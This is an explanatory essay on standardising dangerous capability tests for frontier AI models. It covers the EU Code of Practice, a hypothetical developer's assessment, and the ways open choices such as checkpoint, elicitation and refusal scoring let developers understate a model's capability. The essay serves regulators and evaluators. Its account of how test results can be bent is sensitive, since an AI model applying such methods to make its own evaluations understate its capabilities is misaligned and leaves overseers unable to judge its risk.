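# Developer discretion when dangerous capability tests are standardized

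## How a dangerous capability test leads to a decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help someone do it. Most tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or models that escape human control. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before a release, and the results help them decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Each company has mostly designed its own tests, run them on its own models and judged the results by its own rules.

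Governments and standards bodies now prescribe part of this work. A leading example is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 that deals with the most advanced models (the EU Code, for short). Such rules take some choices away from the developer, but an assessment involves a great many. Developer discretion, or latitude, is the set of choices the developer can still make without breaking a rule. Displacement occurs when a rule fixes some choices and the developer then makes greater use of the rest. A standard that looks strict may therefore change less than its drafters hoped. How much displacement is possible depends on what the choices are, which is easiest to see by following a single model through an assessment.

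### One model from training to release

Calder Labs is an imaginary company, Wren is its new model, and all their numbers are imaginary too.

Calder has to determine whether the rules cover Wren. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Wren's training used three times that, so the rules cover it. The EU Code requires less testing for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, meaning it scores no higher and raises no new concerns. An earlier model can serve as the reference if it has passed a full assessment or reached the market before the Code appeared. Wren is clearly stronger than its predecessor, so Calder does the full assessment.

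Calder must also choose which version of Wren to test. Training lasts months, and engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Early checkpoints can continue a text but follow instructions badly. Late ones follow instructions well but refuse harmful requests, and a refusal in a weapons test hides the model's capabilities. Calder therefore keeps a helpful-only model, a version without the training that produces refusals. It tests the copy it made in March, although the version that customers will get doesn't finish training until April.

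Calder has announced a launch in early May and its testers need four weeks, so either they start before training ends or the launch slips. A developer's safety framework is the document in which it publishes its rules for testing models and acting on the results. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the testing nonprofit wrote for a hypothetical developer, is an example of such a document. Calder's framework names trigger points, which are events or quantities, such as a date or an amount of training compute, that set off an evaluation. In a November revision, METR (2025) placed trigger points throughout development and deployment. Calder's framework has one at the end of March, and the testers start then.

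For biology, the developer chooses 40 written problems about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. It could instead have used multiple-choice questions or hired experts to coax harmful help out of the model (red-teaming), but the score would have meant something different in each case.

Testers also have to bring out the most Wren can do. The prompting, fine-tuning, tools and computing they use for this are called elicitation, and its effect can be large. For example, allowing more attempts raises the chance of success. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.2 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, which testers call pass@5. Whether the 20% or the 67% matters depends on whether a real attacker could try five times and recognise the attempt that worked. In the hacking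 exercises, Wren also needs a scaffold (or harness), because it could only describe an attack without a terminal to type commands into. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

A score means little without a comparison. One option is a human baseline, the performance of a defined group of people on the same problems. Calder pays a dozen working virologists to take the test, and their median score is 24 of 40, or 60%. An uplift study would address the underlying concern more directly, because it measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Its designers must also choose the control condition, which is what the comparison group may use, such as the internet but no AI model. Calder decides that it does not have time for an uplift study.

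Wren gets 22 problems right and 14 wrong, and refuses to answer the other four even though it is a helpful-only model. If refusals count as failures, it scores 22 of 40, or 55%. If the scorers leave them out, it scores 22 of 36, or 61%. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a framework or law requires extra safeguards, and Calder's framework sets its threshold at the virologists' median of 60%. Whether Wren crosses the threshold therefore depends on how the scorers treat the four refusals. If Calder had instead recruited doctoral students with a median of 50%, Wren would have crossed it under either scoring method. The framework did not settle these points beforehand. A pre-committed assessment plan would have settled them by recording, before anyone knew the results, what the testers would test, how, and what each result would mean.

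Calder counts the refusals as failures and gets 55%, which is just enough to require the extra safeguards because its framework happens to include a five-point safety margin. Calder adds a filter that blocks certain biology requests, limits who may use the unfiltered model, tightens security around Wren's files, and then tests whether the filter holds. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the same cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. Calder launches Wren two weeks late, with a system card (or model card), a developer's public report on a model's testing and safeguards.

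In July, Calder trains Wren further and gives it a new tool for long computations, but keeps the name. Someone at Calder has to decide whether the spring results still hold or the whole sequence must start again.

### What the EU Code prescribes

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Code is a voluntary way to meet that duty. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for showing compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it; xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies outside the Code may comply by other appropriate methods, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the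 Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission (2025) undertook to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, so its wording has much the same effect on them as law.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Later that month the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and says the requests covered independent external evaluations, among other subjects. In November the office was still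 analysing the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The rules on testing are mainly in Appendix 3 of the EU Code. Appendix 3.1 requires scientific rigour, which consists of internal validity (the result is accurate within the test), external validity (it is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The glossary's examples of ways to show internal validity include using large enough samples, repeating runs under varied conditions, and keeping test questions out of the training data. Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation strong enough to minimise the risk of underestimating the model.

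Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the danger being tested, and a doctorate or three years of relevant work can serve as evidence of these. They also need adequate computing, engineering support, access to the model and time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most risks and methods. The engineers' job includes finding software bugs and stray refusals that would artificially lower the score, so someone should have fixed the test after Calder's four refusals.

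Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified outsiders to evaluate the model, unless the model is similarly safe or safer, or the developer searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The AI Office is working out who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a scoring system for evaluators' expertise and independence, which was still in development in October 2026. A month later, the Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals on embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

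The Code prescribes the qualities of a testing method, but it does not list the tasks that a model must attempt or the score at which it becomes dangerous. It mentions question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies as examples, and uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research and technology, beyond accepted best practice. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had warned readers not to expect KPIs, or set performance indicators, in the final version. The law firm Paul Weiss found that the final text had less detail on risk frameworks and put more weight on general principles, and complained that it lacked clarity.

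The Code's vagueness is defensible because evaluation methods change quickly, and a fixed list of tasks would soon be outdated and might leak into training data. But it means that the law refers to standardised protocols while the Code it relies on contains none. The EU has started to fill this gap for cyberattacks. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes a group of two consulting firms and France's national testing laboratory that aims, among other things, to standardise evaluations of offensive cyber capability. The article calls this the EU's first attempt to do so for frontier models.

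For each choice Calder faced, the table compares the current Code with a stricter standard that would dictate both tasks and elicitation.

| Choice | Would a standard on tasks and elicitation fix it? | What the EU Code provides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is in scope | No | Full duties for models with systemic risk; lighter ones for "similarly safe or safer" models |
| Checkpoint | No | "Model" covers the relevant versions, including the most advanced and those with few or no safeguards |
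| Date | No | Full assessment before market release; lighter tests at trigger points that the developer picks |
| Tasks | Yes | State-of-the-art methods that suit the risk, plus open-ended testing |
| Elicitation | Yes | At least a match for what relevant misusers could manage |
| Scaffold | Only if it names the tools and computing budget | A match for the model's expected use |
| Comparison group | Not unless the tasks come with a baseline | A report of how scores compare with human baselines, "where applicable" |
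| Scoring | Largely, if the tasks come with a marking scheme | A description of how the developer scored the test |
| Reading against a threshold | No | Measurable risk tiers and a safety margin, both of the developer's making |
| Safeguards | No | Measures that the developer assigns to each tier; no release while the risk is unacceptable |
| Retesting after an update | No | A new assessment when capabilities or use change "materially" |

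For many of the open rows, the EU Code relies on disclosure. Calder makes the choice, then explains it to the AI Office in a confidential report that includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### The case for common methods

Without a common method, a developer can choose the test that its model passes. Suppose five test sets are equally defensible, and a borderline model has an independent 50% chance of scoring below the threshold on each. A developer that runs all five and reports only the most favorable result has a 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, chance of having a reassuring result to report. This is the same formula as pass@5, except that the developer gets the five attempts. Real test sets overlap in what they measure, so the true figure would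 be lower, but running more tests would still raise the chance of a reassuring result. A team acting in good faith can introduce much the same bias if it distrusts a surprising result, tries another test, and stops once the result looks normal.

Common methods would also make results comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation practices of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. Its entries include flexible limits on text length in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. As the arithmetic for Wren showed, a pass@5 score and a single-attempt score are different quantities, so a regulator cannot rank two models by danger if one report uses pass@5 and the other uses single attempts.

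Outside testers could also benefit from a written minimum standard. NPR reported that without uniform rules, they face an imbalance of power with the companies they assess and possible conflicts of interest. With a written standard, they can cite it when a developer offers them only three days with a model that refuses their requests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations outside Europe.

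Standardising a weak test would make its results comparable but no more informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. This is a reason to develop better tests, but hardly a reason to let each developer pick its own.

Suppose the EU consortium or another body succeeds, and Calder's next model must be tested with prescribed tasks and elicitation methods. Calder will still choose the checkpoint, the date, what a score of 55% obliges it to do, and probably the comparison group. It will also still have a launch date to meet. Calder may make these choices as it did before, or the pressure that used to affect its choice of test may start to affect them.

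## Why fixing the method can move discretion elsewhere

The argument that a standard displaces discretion has four premises:

1. An assessment consists of many choices, and a standard on tasks and elicitation fixes only some of them.
2. The open choices can change the result enough to change the decision.
3. A developer gains when its model scores below a capability threshold, because it avoids the cost and delay of extra safeguards. The standard leaves this gain in place.
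4. A developer that can no longer lower a score through the fixed choices will lower it through the open ones, provided the gain still exceeds the cost.

If all four are true, developers will make more use of the choices the standard leaves open, and assessments will improve less than a reader of the standard would expect.

Displacement occurs when developers make more use of the choices still open to them after a rule closes others. Reading a standard is enough to show that open choices remain, and an experiment can show that they affect the outcome, for instance by giving one model two different scaffolds and comparing the scores. Neither shows displacement, which is a change in behaviour, so the evidence for it has to cover the time before and after the rule. If Calder tested a March checkpoint before the standard and still tests a March checkpoint afterwards, it has discretion, but there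 is no displacement because its behaviour hasn't changed.

Fixing one of a developer's choices about a test is progress if the developer leaves its other choices unchanged, and a regulator might as well start with the easiest one to fix. But if the developer adjusts its other choices to get the same score, fixing the easiest one may achieve nothing.

### When bending moves and when it stops

A small model shows when displacement would occur. Its numbers are an illustration and come from no real developer.

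Suppose Calder's next model would score 66% if Calder made every open choice neutrally. Calder's framework requires extra safeguards at 55% or above, so Calder would like the score to be 12 points lower, at 54%. It can lower the score through three choices: testing an earlier checkpoint, giving the model less computing power, and counting refusals as failures. Suppose also that lowering the score by x points through any one choice brings x² units of scrutiny, meaning awkward questions from staff, outside assessors and the regulator. Scrutiny rises faster than x because large departures from neutral are much harder to defend than small ones.

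The lowest-cost plan takes the same number of points from each choice. Taking 4 points from each of three choices costs 3 × 4² = 48, whereas an uneven split of 6, 3 and 3 costs 54. If a standard fixes the computing, Calder needs 6 points from each of the other two choices, which costs 2 × 6² = 72. With n open choices, the lowest cost is 144/n.

| Open choices | Points from each | Total cost | If staying below is worth 60 | If staying below is worth 80 |
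|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 48 | Calder bends the score | Calder bends the score |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | Calder stops | Calder bends the score |
| 1 | 12 | 144 | Calder stops | Calder stops |

At a value of 60, closing one choice ends the bending altogether. At 80, Calder instead bends the checkpoint and refusal choices more, and the final score is still 54%. Someone who compared only the final scores would conclude that the standard had made no difference, and could not tell that Calder's methods had changed.

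Three changes to the assumptions give quite different answers. The first limits how much each choice can lower the score. If the limit is 4 points, Calder was already using all three choices to the full, so it can't make up for the one the standard fixes by getting more from the other two. After the standard, it can lower the score by at most 8 points, so the score is at least 58% and the safeguards apply.

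Suppose instead that there is no threshold and every point off the score is worth 8 to Calder. Calder will take points from each choice until the marginal cost, 2x, reaches 8, which happens at x = 4. It takes 12 points in total with three choices open and 8 with two, because closing a choice removes the 4 points taken there and doesn't affect the others. Displacement in the original model therefore comes from the threshold, since taking only 11 points off the score would have been worth nothing to Calder. Capability thresholds tend to work like this, so displacement is a reasonable worry for AI testing.

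Finally, suppose every point carries a penalty of 4, however many Calder has already taken from the same choice. Then 12 points carry a penalty of 48 whether Calder uses three choices, two or one, so closing choices deters nothing until all of them are closed. A partial standard deters only if large departures are disproportionately hard to defend, which depends on whether anyone is checking.

The model does not determine which of these cases holds in practice. A direct test would compare how the same developers made their other choices before and after a standard fixed their tasks and elicitation. The EU Code does not yet make this test possible, because it prescribes no tasks. Car testing, criminal sentencing and psychology offer indirect evidence.

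### Carmakers and the new laboratory test

The EU adopted binding limits on the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars in 2009. At the time, the official figures came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test in which every car follows the same sequence of speeds on rollers, but much else was up to the carmaker. According to *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment, carmakers charged the battery before the test, over-inflated the tyres and removed parts to save weight.

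The gap between cars' official CO2 figures and what they emitted on the road widened. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts it at 4% for new cars in 2001 and about 37% in 2016. An earlier report from the same research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation's *From laboratory to road* (2018), estimated 39% for 2017, using data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. The widening gap cancelled about two-thirds of the efficiency gains that carmakers had made on paper since 2001, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy 'gap' stabilising*.

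The timing suggests that the limits helped widen the gap. In Transport & Environment's series, it grew by about one point a year from 2000 to 2008 and by nearly three points a year from 2008 to 2017. But the NEDC was also a poor guide to ordinary driving. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) pointed out that its designers never meant it to measure average emissions, and stressed that the analysis was not meant to incriminate carmakers. The growing gap is still evidence that open choices matter and that people use them under pressure, but it is not yet evidence of displacement, which would require a rule that closed some of those choices.

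That rule came in September 2017, when the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began to replace the NEDC. The new test was longer and more realistic, and it ruled out many of the old tricks. But the changeover gave carmakers a reason to want high CO2 figures on the new test. Their limits for 2020 and 2021 still applied to NEDC results, so they benefited from keeping those low. The Commission proposed to set the 2025 and 2030 limits as percentage cuts from the 2021 WLTP level, so a higher WLTP figure in 2021 would make the later limits easier to meet. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* (2018) says the Commission had unintentionally created "a huge incentive" to push the WLTP values up.

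In July 2018 the Commission said that carmakers were responding to it. Müller's (2018) *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* reported that the Commission's Joint Research Centre had found declared WLTP emissions to be 4.5% higher than measured values on average, and up to 13% higher for some models. There was also "some evidence" that carmakers set up their cars differently for the two tests. The sample was 114 data sets, according to Auto Express' *Car makers may already be manipulating new emissions tests*. The Commission's note, which Transport & Environment quotes at length, describes WLTP tests that began with a depleted battery, ran without the stop-start system and used a different pattern of gear changes, and estimates the effect of these at about 5%.

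Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* calculates how the two effects could combine. In its example, a car would emit 100 g/km in an honest WLTP test. The test set-up raises this to 105, and the declaration to about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives a limit of 93.5 g/km, only 6.5% below the honest test result.

The carmakers denied it. Müller reported that BMW pointed to a statement by Germany's industry association that reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive. Volkswagen ruled out any artificial increase for its brands. They had a point about the incentives, since many countries tax cars by their CO2 figure. Transport & Environment argued from the same fact that the carmakers must have colluded, because none would accept higher taxes alone. That is an inference about motive, which the test data don't show.

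Later data confirmed the over-declaration, but not the motive. Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles*, examined approval documents from the first year of the new test. For the highest-emitting version in each of 166 vehicle families, the declared value was less than 5% above the measured one in 70% of cases and more than 10% above it in 4%. The documents came from only two approval authorities and eight carmakers. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, had much broader coverage, with more than 11 million cars from 2020. They found an average over-declaration of 4.8% among cars with combustion engines. Hyundai and Kia averaged less than 2%, while Seat averaged more than 6%.

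Some of this was innocent. A carmaker that had run only one test had to declare at least 1% more than it measured. Suarez and colleagues explain that a cautious figure also protects a carmaker from failing later checks on cars from the production line.

This is a less clear case of displacement than the headlines implied. Under the old test, carmakers could declare lower values than they had measured, and Transport & Environment says they abused this. The WLTP rules barred declarations below the measured value but set no upper limit, and declarations then went up. Carmakers had also used a charged battery to lower results under the old test and, according to the Commission, used a flat one to raise them under the WLTP. So they did turn to whatever the new rules left open. But they also now wanted high results instead of low ones, and that alone could explain the new behaviour. I would not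 expect the same ambiguity in AI testing, where developers would still want low scores after a standard was introduced.

The EU closed part of the gap quickly. It now calculates the 2025 and 2030 limits from measured values, which gives 93.6 g/km for 2025. The ratios in Suarez and colleagues' data imply that declared values would have given about 98 g/km. But the limits for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values, so carmakers still had a reason to over-declare in 2020. Setting up a car to burn more fuel can also inflate measured values, so the Commission proposed a separate rule requiring the same set-up in both tests.

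The new test clearly narrowed the gap between official figures and on-road results. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 18% for new cars in 2021 and 19% in 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids, based on readings from on-board fuel meters in about 8 million cars. Drivers' own fuel records gave 11–12%. The Commission's figures for 2021, reported in Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*, were 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel. All of these are well below the peak under the NEDC.

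Plug-in hybrids are the exception. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value, mainly because owners drive on electricity far less than the WLTP assumes. Partly as a result, the official emissions of cars with engines fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while their estimated road emissions fell by 1%. A carmaker can now lower its official average by selling more plug-in hybrids, without changing how it tests its cars. Taxes and subsidies that depend on the official values also encourage these sales, so higher sales need not be a deliberate response to the stricter test.

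### Judges and prosecutors

Sentencing guidelines in the United States are the classic example of a reform thought to displace discretion. The guidelines give judges a range of sentences based on the offence and the defendant's criminal record. But prosecutors choose the charges, and can drop a serious one in return for a guilty plea (charge bargaining). If the charge largely determines the sentence, limiting the judge gives the prosecutor more control over the outcome. Criminologists call this the hydraulic effect, because discretion restricted in one place is thought to move to another, like a fluid under pressure.

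The theory that sentencing guidelines shift discretion to prosecutors is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Vance, Bushway and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing the Value of the Bargain*, noted how little empirical research had tested it. For a long time, most scholars assumed it was true. In Minnesota, researchers tested it on data collected by the state's guidelines commission and concluded that displacement was not inevitable and had not undone the reform. In the District of Columbia's Superior Court, plea bargaining changed after guidelines were introduced, but there was no significant evidence that discretion or disparity had shifted to prosecutors. Neither finding comes from the federal court system, where the complaint is most familiar.

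These negative findings could have missed a shift in discretion, because the few studies of the question usually measure discretion by the rate of charge bargaining, as Vance and colleagues observed. If prosecutors struck the same number of bargains but each bargain took more years off the sentence, the rate would not change. Someone studying AI developers could make the same mistake by counting how many developers test an early checkpoint and ignoring how much earlier those checkpoints have become.

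A regulator can also try to limit discretion where it has moved. As US attorney general, John Ashcroft generally barred federal prosecutors from charge bargaining and told them to oppose most requests for sentences below the guideline range, according to a commentary on FindLaw. Both rules had exceptions, so prosecutors kept some discretion.

Sentencing is a weaker analogy for AI than car testing because judges and prosecutors are different people with different aims. A prosecutor may not want to restore the sentence that a judge would have chosen. Calder, by contrast, controls both the choices that a standard would fix and the ones it would leave open, and it makes all of them with the same launch date in mind.

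### False positives in psychology

The best estimates of how much a few open choices can affect a result come from psychology. By convention, psychologists call an effect statistically significant if a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated how that 5% rate changes when researchers can choose among analyses. They generated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect and counted how often at least one permissible analysis gave a significant result.

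| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Whether to add 10 observations to each group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

They also demonstrated this with a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. With enough freedom in the analysis, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than the others, a difference that was statistically significant at a conventional level.

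All of this can happen without dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a particular result. In roughly 30 articles, they found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and each cut-off was defensible. Calder's decision about four refusals was the same kind of choice.

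The simulations measure the effect of open choices. They don't test whether researchers switch from one choice to another, but they do show what would happen if they did. If a researcher exploits all four choices and then can no longer drop a condition, the false-positive rate falls from 60.7% to 30.9%. This matches the case in which Calder had already used every choice to its limit. But if a researcher only chose between outcomes, the rate was 9.5%. If a journal forbids that and the researcher starts dropping conditions instead, the rate rises to 12.6%.

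Simmons and colleagues' own remedy leaves most choices to researchers but requires them to disclose what they chose. Authors must decide in advance when to stop collecting data, list every variable and condition, and report the results with and without any exclusions. Medical researchers go further by registering clinical trials before they begin. Disclosure makes every choice harder to abuse, including those nobody thought to prohibit, although Simmons and colleagues concede that it won't stop deliberate deception. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) later described the improvements in their field as dramatic, but they were judging a reform they had helped to start.

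### Reasons to expect less displacement

Developers also gain from showing that their models are capable. Customers pay for capability, and a developer that advertises an excellent programmer will have trouble explaining why the same model is bad at finding software flaws. In the cost model, this lowers the value of staying below the threshold. If that value is 80 and a weak result would lose Calder 25 in prestige, the net gain is 55. Calder would still bend the score with three open choices, when doing so costs 48, but not with two, when it costs 72. Developers might therefore still bend results despite this incentive, but a partial standard may be enough to stop them.

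How far this argument applies depends on the danger. Hacking skills overlap with skills customers pay for, but few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens. A developer can also advertise its best score on a commercial benchmark and report less than its best score on a weapons test, because the two tests can use different tools or versions of the model. Carmakers made a similar argument when they claimed that high emissions figures would hurt them. The claim was true, but they over-declared their emissions anyway, though partly for legitimate reasons.

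Another objection is that assessments need some judgement, so an open choice is not necessarily a loophole. In a 2018 draft regulation, the European Commission accepted that the WLTP car test could not work without some margin of tolerance, but held that carmakers should not exploit it. It proposed correcting the results for specific tolerances, so that a car tested at the edge of the permitted range would get roughly the same figure as one tested in the middle. AI testers could sometimes do something similar, for example by reporting a score under both treatments of refusals, but they have no such correction for a checkpoint that nobody tested.

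This objection seems right that judgement is needed, but it doesn't settle who should exercise it. The person who decides whether four refusals count as failures doesn't have to work for the company that wants to launch the model.

The most hopeful reply is that fixing some choices makes the others easier to see. If every developer runs the same tasks with the same elicitation, a regulator who finds a surprisingly low score has fewer explanations to check. Bending the remaining choices should then cost more, and in the cost model this can deter Calder even when staying below the threshold is worth 80. If closing one choice also makes each point taken from the others 20% more costly to defend, the cost with two open choices rises from 72 to 86.4, and Calder stops because that exceeds 80.

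The history of the WLTP supports this, though the common test exposed the problem only because somebody also held the figures that the carmakers would rather not have used. ICCT's *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values* records that the Commission found the inflated declarations within a year of the test's introduction and revised its rules in December 2018. The Commission could do this because it had both the measured and the declared values. The ICCT complained that outsiders could not tell the two apart in the public database. For AI, the equivalent would be results from the checkpoints, tools and scoring rules that the developer decided against. A developer that never ran those tests has no such results to hand over.

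## Which checkpoint is tested

A standard for tasks and elicitation would still let Calder test the March checkpoint of Wren and release the April one. How much this matters depends on how Calder changed Wren between the two.

### Four things called "the model"

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then spend weeks or months on post-training, in which they reward the model for solving problems and following instructions, and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Post-training probably adds little knowledge of viruses, but it can change how well the model uses what it knows. For example, it can affect whether the model follows a long set of instructions to the end or calls software in the right format.

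Before launch, the developer also puts safeguards around the model. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI adds fixed safety instructions to business customers' conversations and runs filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons. "The model" in a test report can therefore mean any of four versions.

| Version | What a test of it can show | What the test leaves open |
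|---|---|---|
| Near-final checkpoint | Roughly what the finished model will be able to do, while there is still time to act on it | What the last weeks of training add |
| Release candidate (the finished model, without outside filters) | How the model treats someone who gets past the filters | Capabilities that its refusals hide |
| Helpful-only model | What the model can do for someone who has overcome its refusals | How hard the refusals are to overcome |
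| Product with all its safeguards | What an ordinary customer can get | What happens if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model |

A capability threshold concerns how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, because that determines which safeguards it needs. Testing the finished product for this purpose would be circular, since the developer would be treating the success of a safeguard, such as a filter, as evidence that the model doesn't need it. The finished product is the right version to test when checking whether the safeguard works.

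Anthropic tested both a helpful-only version and the fully trained version of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, for the ability to run political influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of running one on its own, and the fully trained version refused to try. Either result alone would have been less reassuring, because refusals can hide an ability, and a lack of ability today doesn't show that refusals will hold in a stronger model.

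The versions can perform very differently. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but different safeguards. Fable scores about as well as Mythos except on subjects that set off its safety filters, where it scores about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A regulator who tested only Fable would learn little about what a thief could do with the weights.

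OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) shows a similar gap for o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. On written questions about making a biological weapon, the versions OpenAI intended to launch refused everything that involved operational planning, while the helpful-only version scored above 20% in each of five stages of the process. Another test had 108 questions about laboratory protocols that contained a serious error. Of all the versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini that OpenAI tried, only a helpful-only o3 with web access beat the median expert's score of 42%. A report limited to the launch version would have put o3 below that expert. Web access may explain part of the result, because OpenAI had adapted the questions from a published set and could not rule out that online discussion of it had helped.

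### What outside testers receive

Outside testers sometimes get a version between these categories. In April 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off its biology filter, but the checkpoints still refused some requests.

This mattered more on some tests than on others. On the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory work, the later checkpoint refused nothing and scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. On a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, it fully or partly refused 23% of the time. In a protein design exercise, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. SecureBio also found that the checkpoint rejected fewer harmful prompts than the earlier GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's filters had been on, so the comparison couldn't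 show which of the two would be safer in public use.

SecureBio gave its question-and-answer tests only to the later checkpoint. Its experts talked to both checkpoints, for about 22 hours in total, and described them in similar terms. Testing both checkpoints with the same questions would have shown how much GPT-5.5 was still changing, which would have helped people judge whether the results applied to the released version.

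The version can also vary within a single report. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that it ran its tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, but left the protections for minors on when it tested answers to users under 18. Both choices suit their purpose. OpenAI adds that the scores it shows for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. This could matter when an older model serves as the safe reference model under the EU Code, because the new model will pass the comparison more easily if the older one has improved since its launch.

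In an index from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai as having run their final safety tests on the versions they released. It recorded nothing about this for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though they may also have tested the versions they released.

### Testing a model before it is finished

Developers have a good reason to test early, because they can still change their plans when the results come in. But they then have to decide whether those results apply to the model they eventually release.

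When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, some readers noticed that it often scored below its preview version in the system card. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its dangerous capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. The blogger thezvi quotes the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and concludes that the card was largely about a different model. Roon had referred only to the dangerous capability tests and some other benchmarks, but those tests mattered most for deciding which safeguards o1 needed.

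Roon defended the tests by saying that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way, and that the tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to show off what they could do. But testing a weaker checkpoint undermines a safety certification, because the released model could be more dangerous than the tests indicate. It would do no harm in advertising, since customers would get more than the developer promised.

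Following instructions better can have a large effect on a model's results in tests that require it to use tools. In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures in its own tests of o1 were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Suppose a checkpoint solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. If further training turned half of those 42 into successes, the model would solve 61 tasks without having learned anything new about hacking.

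xAI ran all its evaluations of Grok 4 Fast on what it called a "near-final release checkpoint", with safeguards removed for the tests on weapons and hacking. xAI does not describe what changed between that checkpoint and the release. Its main finding was that Grok 4 Fast came close to the dangerous capabilities of the larger Grok 4 but remained below them. A small late improvement could overturn that if the gap was narrow, and xAI printed no Grok 4 scores beside the new ones for readers to check.

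### Why the released o3 scored lower

Later versions of a model don't always score higher. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released a different version four months later. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested both on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy, and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

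| Version of o3 | Computing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
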